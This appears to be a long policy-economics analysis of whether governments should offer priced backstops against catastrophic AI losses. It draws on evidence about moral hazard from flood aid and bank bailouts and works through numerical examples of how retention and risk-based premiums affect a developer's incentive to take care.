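After the payments outage, an American government could protect victims and customers without rescuing the developer's owners. It could pay the victims and recover the developer's $40 billion, then cancel the shares, prosecute managers who had broken the law, and have an administrator run the models until hospitals and banks had moved to other suppliers. The owners would lose everything, as in an ordinary bankruptcy, so the rescue would give them no new reason to be careless.

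So a backlash makes it unlikely that the government would rescue the guilty developer's shareholders, but the government could still help everyone else. A backlash can also create new claims for help. If regulators order every developer to switch off its agents, businesses that rely on them will lose money because of a government decision and will ask the government to compensate them. American airlines received $5 billion in cash in 2001, partly as compensation for the days when the government had grounded their planes.

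A backlash would give developers some reason to be careful, but too little, because it falls on the whole industry. If one developer's accident cut the value of four rivals by $20 billion each, that developer would bear none of the $80 billion loss. Trout describes how American nuclear operators responded to this problem after Three Mile Island. They called themselves hostages of each other, set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and later tied their insurance premiums to its findings. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from being able to do the same job.

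The second premise of the case for a priced backstop therefore holds fairly well for the victims of a sudden AI disaster and for businesses that depend on the damaged services. It may also hold for developers that were not at fault, if the whole industry is in danger. For the owners of the developer at fault, the evidence is against it, unless officials come to believe that they cannot keep the developer's models running without those owners.

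### Losses no government can cover

In 2023 Altman signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it. No state can insure against extinction, because insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered it, and extinction would leave no one in either group. A government's ability to pay would also be limited after a catastrophe that left survivors but destroyed most of the economy. It can pay only with what it can tax, borrow or print, and printed money is worth only what people can still buy with it.

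Nobody can expect a bailout after extinction, so the prospect of a bailout cannot make developers careless about that risk. The people who run a developer have a reason for caution because they would die too. But if a thousand people run it, they are only about one in eight million of the people they put at risk. A government could tax developers for creating the risk of extinction, but the tax would not buy them any insurance. If a government charged developers for a backstop against smaller disasters, this would reduce the risk of extinction only where the same precautions work against both, as better containment of agents during testing might.

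## Whether the expectation of rescue makes people take more risk

Households and businesses have good reason to expect government help if a sudden AI disaster harms them. That expectation is harmful only if it changes what people do beforehand. Economists have looked for such changes mainly among households at risk of flooding and among lenders to large banks.

### Flood aid and flood insurance

After floods in 2002, European governments gave their citizens billions of euros in aid. In *Charity hazard*, Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007) asked why people had not insured more of the damage. One explanation is that they expected aid, though that argument is theoretical. Another is that people often treat a very small chance as zero or believe their own risk is below average, as Trout notes in his review of research on insurance. A homeowner who never thinks about floods will go without insurance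 whether or not she expects help.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to see whether people buy less insurance after they receive aid. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, combined American households' yearly purchases of flood insurance from 2000 to 2011 with records of two federal aid programmes, one that gives grants for uninsured damage and one that offers low-interest loans.

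Simply comparing aid with insurance purchases would mislead, because well-insured places need less aid. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), an earlier version limited to Florida, uses elections to get around this. American governments tend to spend more on disaster aid in election years and in closely contested areas. If one county gets bigger grants than a similar county for that reason, and its residents then buy less insurance, the grants are the likely cause. The method fails if elections affect insurance in some other way.

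In the national study, grants reduced the average amount of flood insurance bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That is about 3% of average cover, but more than the average flood grant of $2,984. The number of households with a policy did not fall, probably because the government requires grant recipients to buy one. The study does not show what would happen without that rule.

Loans had no consistent effect on insurance. A homeowner who borrows $50,000 from the government at 4% over 30 years repays about $86,000, so she still bears the loss and has a reason to insure. If businesses respond the same way, a loan guarantee like the one for Jaguar Land Rover would discourage insurance less than a grant of the same size.

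The effect also depended on the size of the grant. In the Florida version, insurance cover fell by nearly $18,700 in the areas with the largest average grants and rose by more than $20,500 in the areas with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who receive a large grant start to treat aid as a substitute for insurance, while people who receive a small one learn how little it pays for. Flood grants are modest, and the maximum in 2012 was $31,900. Aid after an AI catastrophe might be much larger and, judging by these results, might displace more insurance.

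Other American data suggest the opposite. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* finds that federal payouts in a county raised the number of flood policies by 5.2% the next year and their total insured value by 4.6%. But payouts follow floods, and a flood reminds residents of the danger, so this increase could occur even if the money discouraged insurance. The rule that aid recipients must buy a policy would also raise both figures.

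These studies measure what people do after receiving aid, but the third premise is about what they expect. Surveys can measure expectations directly. Andor, Osberghaus and Simora (2017), in *Natural disasters and governmental aid*, surveyed German homeowners and found substantial charity hazard in insurance among those in flood-prone areas. However, people who expect aid may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how much they worry about floods.

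### Whether people with cover take less care

People who buy less insurance do not necessarily take less care. For example, a family can cancel its flood insurance and still move the boiler out of the cellar to protect it from flooding.

Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral hazard in natural disaster insurance markets*, compared insurance cover with precautions in household surveys from Germany and the United States. They found no moral hazard across two kinds of natural hazard and four statistical models. Trout cites this result and a 2019 article by Botzen and colleagues, which argues that insurance and prevention may go together. He thinks the badly priced federal flood programme would probably make people careless without quirks of psychology.

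Surveys of homeowners can hide moral hazard because people who worry more tend both to buy insurance and to protect their homes. If an anxious homeowner would take ten precautions without insurance and eight with it, she still looks more careful than an uninsured neighbour who takes three. The people in these surveys also held actual insurance policies, which is different from hoping for a rescue. The results therefore show that insurance does not always lead people to neglect precautions, but they are only indirect evidence about bailouts.

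The evidence about governments is less reassuring. The Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* describes work by the economists Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt on 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They found that past foreign aid weakened governments' incentives to protect against disasters. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes much federal disaster aid, but the finding is relevant to AI because it concerns protection itself, and organisations rather than families. The main difficulty with the finding is that poor countries receive more aid and can also afford less protection, so researchers have to separate the effect of aid from that of poverty.

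### Reading a guarantee from a bank's borrowing costs

Lenders to a large bank want extra interest for the chance that it fails and does not repay them. They accept less if they expect the government to repay them. Leaving out compensation for bearing risk, the extra interest they need is roughly:

chance of insolvency × chance of no rescue × share of the loan lost without a rescue

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent this year, and its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. If they are 95% sure of a rescue, they need an extra 0.05% a year in interest to cover the expected loss, or $5 million on $10 billion of debt. If they are only 87% sure, they need 0.13%, or $13 million, so a modest loss of confidence more than doubles the extra interest. Economists can observe the interest rate, estimate the chance of insolvency and the lenders' losses from the bank's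 accounts and share price, and so work out how likely lenders think a rescue is.

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses market prices to estimate how likely creditors thought a rescue of the largest American banks was. After the 2008 crisis, those banks paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt than before at the same risk of insolvency. According to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), a summary by the American Economic Association, prices for six banks implied about a 5% chance before the crisis that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. That figure rose to about 10% afterwards, and eventually to as much as 20%. The model's average estimate of the chance of a rescue is still about 87%.

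These levels depend heavily on the model. In a 2020 editorial, Duffie reported from an earlier version of the same research that the chance of rescue had fallen from 65% before Lehman Brothers failed to about 20% in the following decade. Both versions find a decline, but the earlier one implies that a rescue is now unlikely, while the later one implies that it is very likely.

The newest estimate comes from Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*. A bank's interest costs can rise because its finances have weakened, which makes default more likely, or because its lenders have lost faith in a rescue, which leads it to borrow less and makes default less likely. If interest costs rise while the chance of default falls, the reason is probably lower expectations of rescue. The extra interest that large American banks pay on unsecured debt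 rose by 0.34 percentage points after 2010. Falasconi attributes 0.28 points to lower expectations of rescue and 0.18 points to weaker finances, partly offset by a reduction of 0.12 points from stricter regulation. This breakdown relies on a detailed model of banking, so it has the same weakness as the other estimates.

### What the option market implied about shareholders

Bank rescues usually benefit lenders, but shareholders may expect to benefit too. In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) looked for this expectation in the prices of put options, which work like crash insurance because they pay out when a share price falls below a set level.

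Suppose shares in two banks are worth $100 each. An investor can buy an option on each bank that pays the amount by which its share falls below $80, or a single option on the pair that pays the amount by which their combined value falls below $160. Suppose also that if both banks crash and the government rescues them, it stops their combined value from falling below $140.

| What happens | Two separate options pay | The joint option pays |
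| --- | --- | --- |
| One bank falls to $40, the other rises to $120 | $40 | $0 |
| Both fall to $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Both start to fall, and a rescue stops them at $70 | $20 | $20 |

Suppose each bank has a 1% chance of crashing alone, and there is a further 1% chance that both crash. Without a rescue, the separate options pay $1.60 on average and the joint option pays $0.80. With a rescue, they pay $1.00 and $0.20. The joint option loses a larger share of its value because it pays only when both banks crash, which is when the government would step in. An unusually cheap joint option is therefore a sign that investors expect the government to rescue the sector.

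Kelly and colleagues found this pattern in US options traded between 2003 and 2009. In March 2009, options on individual financial firms cost 69% more than an option on the whole financial sector, a gap of 12.4 cents per dollar insured. Before the crisis, the gap had never exceeded 3.3 cents. The gap should have shrunk during the crisis, because financial shares had begun to rise and fall together. Kelly and colleagues estimate that the expected rescue cut the price of insuring against a crash of the sector by 73% on average and was worth $282 billion to shareholders, though they call these figures approximations that depend on their model.

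Two checks support their explanation. The gap grew by 31% on average in the five days after government announcements that made a rescue more likely, and shrank by 38% after announcements that made one less likely. And after allowing for risk, no such gap appeared when technology shares crashed by a similar amount between 2000 and 2002.

Kelly and colleagues argue that shareholders can gain even from a rescue meant for creditors, because nobody knows beforehand exactly how officials will treat shareholders, and because a troubled bank starts losing value well before its shares are worthless.

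### From cheaper money to riskier behaviour

If the price of a bank's debt reflects an implicit guarantee, lenders expect a rescue, but the bank may not be taking more risk because of it. The expectation could encourage risk because lenders who expect a rescue stop charging risky banks more than safe ones. Forssbæck and Nielsen studied 123 American bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013 and found that, where a bailout was more likely, the interest on a bank's riskier debt depended less on the bank's chance of distress. The effect disappeared when they left out the largest banks. Hett and Schmidt found that the link between a firm's risk and the market's pricing weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 and almost vanished after Lehman failed. The effect was strongest for large financial institutions, and non-financial firms showed nothing comparable.

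Banks also changed their behaviour when the subsidy shrank. Duffie says that the prospect of a bailout led the largest banks to expand fast on cheap borrowed money before 2008, and that they were much less eager to grow afterwards. Falasconi notes that banks pulled back from risky corporate loans and bonds after 2010. In his model, lower expectations of rescue explain about half of the increase in the extra return that banks demand for holding risky assets, and stricter regulation explains most of the rest. Both changes followed the same crisis, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. Still, the evidence that expecting a rescue encourages large banks to take risks is fairly strong.

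### What each party in AI would do differently

Shareholders can benefit from the expectation of a rescue before any disaster, even if they expect to lose everything in the rescue itself, because their company borrows more cheaply and its customers complain less about one-sided contracts. If they expect officials to leave them some of their shares, as Japan did with TEPCO's shareholders, or to cap the company's liability, they also have less reason to pay for safeguards.

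Managers who decide how long to test a model may care more about their careers than about the company's value in a disaster. Trout cites research showing that managers stay in a job for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for very rare accidents. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%, a manager who stays for three years has about a 6% chance of being in charge when one happens. A rescue in which senior managers lose their jobs, as at Silicon Valley Bank, would give them no extra reason to be careless, but one that kept them in place might.

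**Lenders** who expected a rescue would charge less, lend more and ask fewer questions, especially with the developers that the government would find hardest to replace. The research on banks is the most relevant to lenders, but Hett and Schmidt's finding for non-financial firms is a reason not to assume that it applies to AI developers. A frontier developer has no depositors and has never received a rescue, so lenders have much less reason to count on one than they had with Citigroup.

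**Business customers.** A bank that expects emergency aid could buy less outage insurance, keep weaker backup arrangements and accept a less protective contract with its supplier. The flood studies suggest it would cut the insurance first. But a bank has risk managers and a regulator, and it may estimate more precisely than a household what aid it could get. A small shop is more like the Florida homeowners, although its owner may never think about the risk.

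An insurer that expected the government to cap its losses would sell more AI cover, charge less for it and spend less on inspecting customers. Insurers have instead been getting permission to exclude AI from their policies, which suggests that they expect to bear the losses themselves. Expectations of a rescue could still hurt insurers, because a business that counts on public aid will not pay much for a policy. Developers and customers would then lose the inspections and safety advice that insurers sometimes provide.

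### When bankruptcy has already capped the loss

The third premise faces a serious objection as it applies to developers. Bankruptcy already caps what their owners can lose. If officials wiped out the shareholders in a rescue, as Duffie says they generally did with banks in 2008 and 2009, the owners would be no better off than in bankruptcy, so expecting a rescue could not make them less careful about the accident itself.

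Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, observes that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages a court awards, is already a form of moral hazard. On this view, ending the expectation of a bailout would leave victims poorer without making developers more careful.

The objection is mostly right about what happens to owners after an accident, but a rescue that wipes them out can still make a developer less safe, because it affects what lenders charge beforehand. Suppose an accident would cost the owners $40 billion and the lenders another $30 billion. The $500 million safety measure described earlier cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, so it saves the owners $400 million on average and the lenders $300 million. If the lenders notice the measure and reduce their interest charges by that $300 million, it is worth $700 million to the owners,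 and they buy it. If the lenders expect the government to repay them, they charge the same low rate either way, so the measure is worth only $400 million to the owners, and they don't buy it.

Lenders can discourage a developer from taking risks only if they can judge how safe it is. Insurers find that difficult, and lenders have even less practice. Lenders probably pay more attention to whether a developer can earn enough to cover its debts than to whether its AI agents might disable a payment network. If so, an expected rescue would remove only a weak restraint on risk-taking.

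The objection also assumes that owners have only today's assets to lose. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout describes, owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If those profits were worth $60 billion on top of the $40 billion in assets, bankruptcy would cost the owners $100 billion, and the $500 million measure would be worth buying. But if they were certain that officials would save the company and leave them their shares, they would lose only the $40 billion, and the measure would no longer pay for itself. So the hope of a rescue that spares shareholders reduces caution most at highly valued developers, which otherwise have the most reason to be careful. Past rescues suggest that officials are unlikely to spare the shareholders of a developer that caused the disaster.

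### Competition and overconfidence

In 2024 Trout treated the inability to pay damages as the main reason AI developers take too little care, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If this intuition is right, the hope of a bailout cannot be the main reason either.

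Friedman's preferred explanation is the race for customers and for more powerful models. A developer that moves staff and computing power to safety may fall behind rivals that do not. He quotes Musk saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised others would build it without him: "Now it's pedal to the metal on humanoid robots and digital superintelligence." Safety research also costs a lot upfront, and competitors can copy much of it.

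Competition can outweigh the fear of a loss even without limited liability. Suppose the $500 million measure also delays a new model by a month, and the developer loses $2 billion of profit to its rivals. Even if the owner would have to pay the full $100 billion after a disaster, the measure saves her only $1 billion a year on average, so she skips it. Society loses much less from the delay than she does, because most of the profit she loses goes to rivals.

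Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the founders think the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 2%, they will expect a measure that halves the risk to save only $50 million a year, even if they would bear the whole loss. They will not pay $500 million for it, and persuading them that no bailout is coming would not change that. Trout expects such mistakes to be common in a young industry that is full of start-ups and has not yet had a catastrophe.

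He argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence suggests too little care but doesn't identify the cause. A company might rush a test because a rival is about to release a model, because its leaders think the model is safe, or because its owners would bear only part of the damage.

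Expected bailouts can also speed up the race between AI developers. Lenders who count on a rescue lend more cheaply, and a developer can use the money to build more data centres and release more agents sooner. Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, such as how carefully they drive and how many miles. Cheap finance mainly affects the amount, and the rapid growth of banks before 2008 fits this pattern. In AI, competition and overconfidence are probably the larger causes of poor safeguards inside developers, while hopes of rescue are more likely to affect how fast developers expand and how little insurance their customers buy.

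### How to measure it in AI

No study has measured whether an expectation of rescue affects AI companies' financing or their spending on safety. A researcher could begin with borrowing costs. If options on a developer's shares imply a 2% yearly chance of default, and lenders would lose half their money in a default without a rescue, then lenders who expect no rescue should want about 1 percentage point of extra interest. If they accept 0.6 points, they are acting as if the chance of a rescue were 40%. But nobody knows what a failed developer's chips and models would sell for, so such an estimate could be as unstable as the ones for banks.

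Changes in borrowing costs would be more reliable evidence than their levels. A researcher could take a series of serious safety incidents and compare developers that the government could easily replace with those it could not. For each incident, she would record how much each developer's chance of default rose and how much more lenders charged it. If lenders expect the government to rescue developers that are hard to replace, they should raise those developers' rates less for the same increase in default risk. That difference should shrink if Congress passes a credible ban on rescues. The statements by Sarah Friar and David Sacks in November 2025 make a poor test because they came within a day of each other and concerned failed investments, not accidents.

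To test whether expecting a rescue makes developers less careful, a researcher would need them to report how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety. After news that made a rescue less likely, she could check whether these resources increased most at the developers whose expected rescue had shrunk most. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the same news affects them all, so she would need many such events before drawing a firm conclusion.

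Customers would be easier to study because there are thousands of them. An insurer could offer outage cover at the same price to a large group of businesses and randomly assign each to read one of two short, true accounts of a past cyberattack. Half would read that the British government guaranteed a loan for Jaguar Land Rover, and the other half that Marks & Spencer had to rely on its own money and insurance. If the first group bought less cover, the hope of rescue would be the likely reason. If both groups bought equally little, either the accounts didn't change what the businesses expected from government, which a follow-up question could check, or the businesses were ignoring the risk whether or not they expected help.

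## How pricing a backstop changes a developer's incentive to take care

Whether charging for an explicit backstop makes a developer more careful depends on how much of a loss the developer still bears itself and how much its premium falls when it becomes safer. The developer's *retention* is the first part of a loss, which it must bear itself. A *risk-based premium* rises with the probability and size of the developer's own losses, whereas a flat fee is the same for careful and careless developers.

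### The gain from taking care

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. As before, an accident does $100 billion of harm and the developer's net worth is $40 billion. Extra care costs $600 million a year, slightly more than the safety measure in earlier examples, and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. It saves society $1 billion a year on average, so the developer ought to buy it. It will do so only if its own gain is more than $600 million. That gain is:

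fall in probability × [*R* + *k*(*H* − *R*)]

*H* is the total harm, and *R* is the part that the developer's owners expect to bear. The last term, *k*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the premium for covering the rest reflects this developer's own risk. With no premium, or a flat one, *k* is 0.

For a backstop that covers losses above $40 billion, the government's average cost is $1.2 billion a year if the developer is careless (2% of $60 billion) and $600 million if it is careful. If the careful developer's premium is lower by the full $600 million difference, *k* is 1. If the discount is only $300 million, *k* is one half. *k* is also one half on average if the government offers the full discount but its auditors recognise the extra care only half the time.

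| Arrangement | *R* | *k* | Developer's yearly gain from care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full liability, with enough assets to pay | $100 billion | 0 | $1.0 billion |
| Bankruptcy, no rescue | $40 billion | 0 | $0.4 billion |
| Even chance of a rescue that saves the owners | $20 billion | 0 | $0.2 billion |
| Explicit backstop, $40 billion retention, flat fee | $40 billion | 0 | $0.4 billion |
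| Explicit backstop, $40 billion retention, fully risk-based premium | $40 billion | 1 | $1.0 billion |
| Explicit backstop, $10 billion retention, flat fee | $10 billion | 0 | $0.1 billion |

Of the three explicit backstops, only the one with a risk-based premium makes the extra care worth its cost to the developer. A backstop that charges a flat fee and covers losses above a $40 billion retention pays the victims, but it leaves the developer exactly as careful as bankruptcy does. It gives a stronger incentive to take care than an implicit backstop only if the owners had thought they might be rescued, and past rescues give the owners of a developer at fault little reason to think so. If they put the chance of rescue at 10%, their gain from the extra care is already $360 million under the implicit backstop, and the explicit one adds only $40 million to it.

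The flat fee with a $10 billion retention is worse than the implicit backstop because it lets the owners keep $30 billion that they would have lost in bankruptcy. An unspoken expectation of rescue would weaken their incentive to take care as much only if they were 75% sure of it. A government that firmly promised a rescue on these terms would create moral hazard where there had been little.

With a $40 billion retention, the developer gains $400 million plus *k* times $600 million from taking care, so care is worth its cost only if *k* is at least one third. With a $10 billion retention, *k* must be at least five ninths.

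### When owners expect a rescue anyway

The owners may not believe that officials will let them lose the $40 billion. Suppose they see an even chance that the government will waive the retention after an accident. They then expect to bear only $20 billion of it, and they pay nothing for the other $20 billion of expected help, because the premium covers only the $60 billion above the retention. Their gain from care is now $200 million plus *k* times $600 million, so *k* must reach two thirds instead of one third for the gain to cover the cost of care. If they are certain of a rescue, even a perfectly risk-based premium raises the gain only to $600 million, which equals the cost of care.

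A government can charge exactly the right price for the cover it has promised and still fail to give a developer the right incentive to take care. This happens when the developer's owners expect the government to also cover, for free, the retention, which is the share of losses the developer is supposed to bear before the promised cover starts. The government could charge for this extra cover too, but only by admitting that it does not mean to enforce the retention.

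### What the formula leaves out

Retention and premiums have the same effect in the formula if they put the same average sum at stake, but they may affect managers differently. Trout's 2025 article on insurance notes that premiums bring expected losses forward and spread them over time. A premium that is $600 million higher appears in this year's accounts, whereas most managers will have left their jobs before any accident. Trout also suspects that beyond a certain level of damage, more liability does little to increase spending on safety. If so, cutting the retention from $40 billion to $10 billion does less harm than the table implies, and the premium matters more.

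Economists have also noticed that a company with limited assets gets a hidden subsidy for care, because the money it spends on care would otherwise go to its victims after an accident. This hardly matters for rare disasters. Here, a developer that spends $600 million on care has $600 million less to lose in an accident, but the chance of an accident is only 1% a year, so the subsidy is worth $6 million a year.

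A government could avoid pricing the backstop by requiring the developer to hold more assets. If the developer had to keep $70 billion that victims could claim, its gain from care would be $700 million without any premium. Trout reports that theorists disagree about whether asset requirements work better than compulsory insurance. Asset requirements may work better where a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the accident's size.

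### The slope of the premium and its level

How much a premium changes with the developer's risk, called its slope, determines how much care the developer takes. Suppose one government charges every developer $1.2 billion, and another charges careless developers $1.2 billion and careful ones $900 million. The first government collects more money, but only the second makes care worth its cost, because the $300 million discount raises the developer's gain from taking care to $700 million.

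The size of the premium affects how much risky activity takes place. Suppose a developer could earn $1.5 billion a year, before accident losses, by putting its agents into payment networks. Without extra care, the agents would do an average of $2 billion of harm a year, of which the owners would bear $800 million. The owners would go ahead and make $700 million. A flat premium of $1.2 billion would turn that into a loss of $500 million, so they would stay out. A developer that could earn $4 billion would pay the premium, go ahead and still skip the extra care.

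Charging for a backstop gives a developer a reason to take more care only if the fee depends on what the developer does. A fixed annual charge for being an AI developer might keep a small company out of the business, but it gives existing developers no reason to deploy fewer agents.

A developer's activity is much easier to observe than its care. An insurer that cannot judge a developer's safety work can still see how large its operations are and which industries use its models. Trout thinks premiums based on these facts would do some good even if they didn't make developers more careful, because competition probably leads developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society.

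### Setting the fee by surveying experts

In an earlier paper (2024), Trout proposed a compulsory government scheme with risk-based fees. It would cover every developer that trains a model above a certain level of *effective compute*, which is the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by an estimate of the algorithms' efficiency. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would supply the probabilities. If the survey put the chance of the payments outage at 2%, the fee for covering $60 billion of losses would be $1.2 billion.

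The people surveyed would include the developers, who know the most about their models and have the most reason to play down the danger. Trout would pay respondents according to the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards honest answers to questions whose true answer nobody can check, such as whether a developer's next model carries a high or low risk of disaster.

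1. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will answer "high".
2. The organisers compare the two. Say 30% answered "high", while the average prediction was 20%.
3. They score each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "High" was more common than people predicted and scores ln(30/20), or +0.41. "Low" was less common than predicted and scores ln(70/80), or −0.13.
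4. They pay each expert according to the score of his or her answer, plus a reward for predicting the others accurately.

This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example, experts who believe the risk is high might predict that 32% of the group will say so, and the others might predict 15%, which gives an average of about 20%. An expert who believes the risk is high therefore expects "high" to be more common than the group predicts and "low" to be less common, while an expert who believes the risk is low expects the opposite. Each expects to earn most by telling the truth, as long as most of the others do too.

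A developer has a competing reason to lie. If the agency averages 100 estimates and the developer reports 0% instead of 2%, the average falls by 0.02 percentage points and its fee falls by $12 million. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this gain or ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Under the second rule, developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. The same incentive might lead a developer to exaggerate a rival's risk. Trout also wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents. He would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and bar participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one.

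The method measures what experts believe, which is not always true. If nearly all of them make the same mistake, the fees will reflect it. Trout says the available studies of the method agree with the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

Trout's sample survey question poses a bigger problem for the incentive to take care, because it covers only how likely a given disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of compute. If the fee depended only on the answer, every developer training at that scale would pay the same, and *k* would be zero. He criticises the fees in America's nuclear liability scheme on similar grounds, because they rose only with a plant's maximum output and could not reward any other precaution. He does mention individual fees for developers, and his scheme needs them. To set those fees, the experts would have to judge each company's precautions, so somebody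 would have to give them that information.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through *quadratic financing*, in which the government adds more to a project's private funding when more contributors support it. The project's total funding is the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If four developers each contribute $1 million, the government adds $12 million, but if one developer contributes the full $4 million, it adds nothing. If shared research cut the cost of the extra care from $600 million to $300 million, the developer would buy that care without any backstop, because the prospect of bankruptcy alone makes it worth $400 million to the developer.

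### What government can demand in return

Trout and colleagues argue in their 2026 report that a government that commits to a backstop in advance can set conditions in return, such as security requirements, transparency rules or premiums. If it waits until after a disaster, it is too late to require the precautions.

Conditions on cover can replace a risk-based premium. If the developer must have cover to operate, and must have the $600 million safety measure to get cover, it will buy the measure whatever *k* is. Private insurers already do this when they refuse to sell cyber cover to firms that let employees log in with only a password. The government would still need to know which measures are worth requiring, as it would with ordinary regulation.

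But if the scheme is voluntary, the owners have little reason to pay for it, because bankruptcy already spares them the $60 billion that the backstop would cover. To make them want it, the government would have to lower the retention, which would weaken their reason to be careful. For the same reason, Trout (2025) argues that the law has to require private insurance against such losses.

Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, for instance on how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. No private evaluator could produce these scores. They would bring premiums closer to each developer's real risk, at least for the dangers the tests cover.

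Some of the report's listed authors work for businesses that would benefit from its proposals. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, and his co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A backstop would let insurers collect premiums on the lower layers of risk while the government took the losses they fear most, and developers would get cover they cannot buy today. The report says its authors do not speak for their employers and do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. It also warns that the federal terrorism insurance programme is a plain subsidy and may have caused moral hazard, a point that an insurer seeking a subsidy would not choose to emphasise.

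### A backstop in layers

The federal backstop that CSIS proposes would take effect in stages. The developer would bear the first layer of a loss, the AI industry would share the second, and the government would pay only for losses above those two layers. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, had funding from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private bodies to verify AI systems. The paper also recommends licensing such bodies, and one of Trout's co-authors works for Fathom.

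CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These figures matter a great deal for the developer's incentives, although CSIS comments that the precise amounts matter less than having the industry pay first. Suppose five equal developers share a $20 billion pool, and the scheme replaces any further liability. The developer at fault then bears its own $500 million and a fifth of the pool, or $4.5 billion in total. Its yearly gain from care is $45 million, about a ninth of what it is under bankruptcy. Its four rivals together gain another $160 million, which gives them some reason to police it, but the combined $205 million is still far less than the care costs. The government's own premium would have to make up the difference, with a *k* of about 70%.

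If the developer's other assets were still exposed to claims above those layers, its gain would be at least the $400 million it gains under bankruptcy. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether the backstop replaces the developer's liability or only pays victims what the developer cannot.

CSIS also explains why the nuclear model, on which this design is based, fits AI imperfectly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. One AI model runs inside thousands of businesses, so Congress would have to decide how much of the retention falls on the developer and how much on the companies that use its model. Shifting more of it to those companies weakens the developer's incentive to take care and strengthens theirs.

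The trigger for payment needs equal care, and CSIS wants the law to specify beforehand what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya attack because the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024. If Congress left an AI trigger that vague, officials would decide after the disaster whether to pay, as they do under an implicit backstop.

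CSIS proposes collecting data on AI incidents before creating a backstop, because Congress would otherwise be authorising one "in the dark". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also considers a backstop plausible only once there is enough incident data to define a trigger. Of the available structures, it rates a backstop best for covering extreme losses but least politically feasible in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. However, reports of small failures may reveal little about a rare, enormous one, and waiting for more data leaves people expecting whatever rescue they expect now.

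Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a private market will develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The treasury would pay nothing in that case, but a flat-fee backstop with a low retention makes developers less careful from the day Congress passes it, even in years without an accident.

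### Whether anyone can price the risk

Insurers have no long record of AI losses, and the models change too fast for one to build up. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, concluded that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk". Developers restrict access to some of their most powerful models, and public tests no longer distinguish well between the leading ones. Trout concedes that a government would face much the same problem, because most of the expertise is inside the companies.

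A rough price may be enough, though. With a $40 billion retention, the developer needs a discount of only $200 million to make extra care worthwhile. The government could be badly wrong about the total premium and still get that discount about right, if it could verify the extra care and knew that it lowered the yearly risk by at least a third of a percentage point. But if officials thought both probabilities were a tenth of their true size, they would set the discount at $60 million, which is too small to persuade the developer to take the extra care.

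Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury invents an attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, by one estimate, and the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version could improve estimates of *H*, the size of the loss. But the insurers assume the attack has succeeded, so they do not estimate how likely it is or how much a particular precaution would reduce its chances. A risk-based premium needs both estimates.

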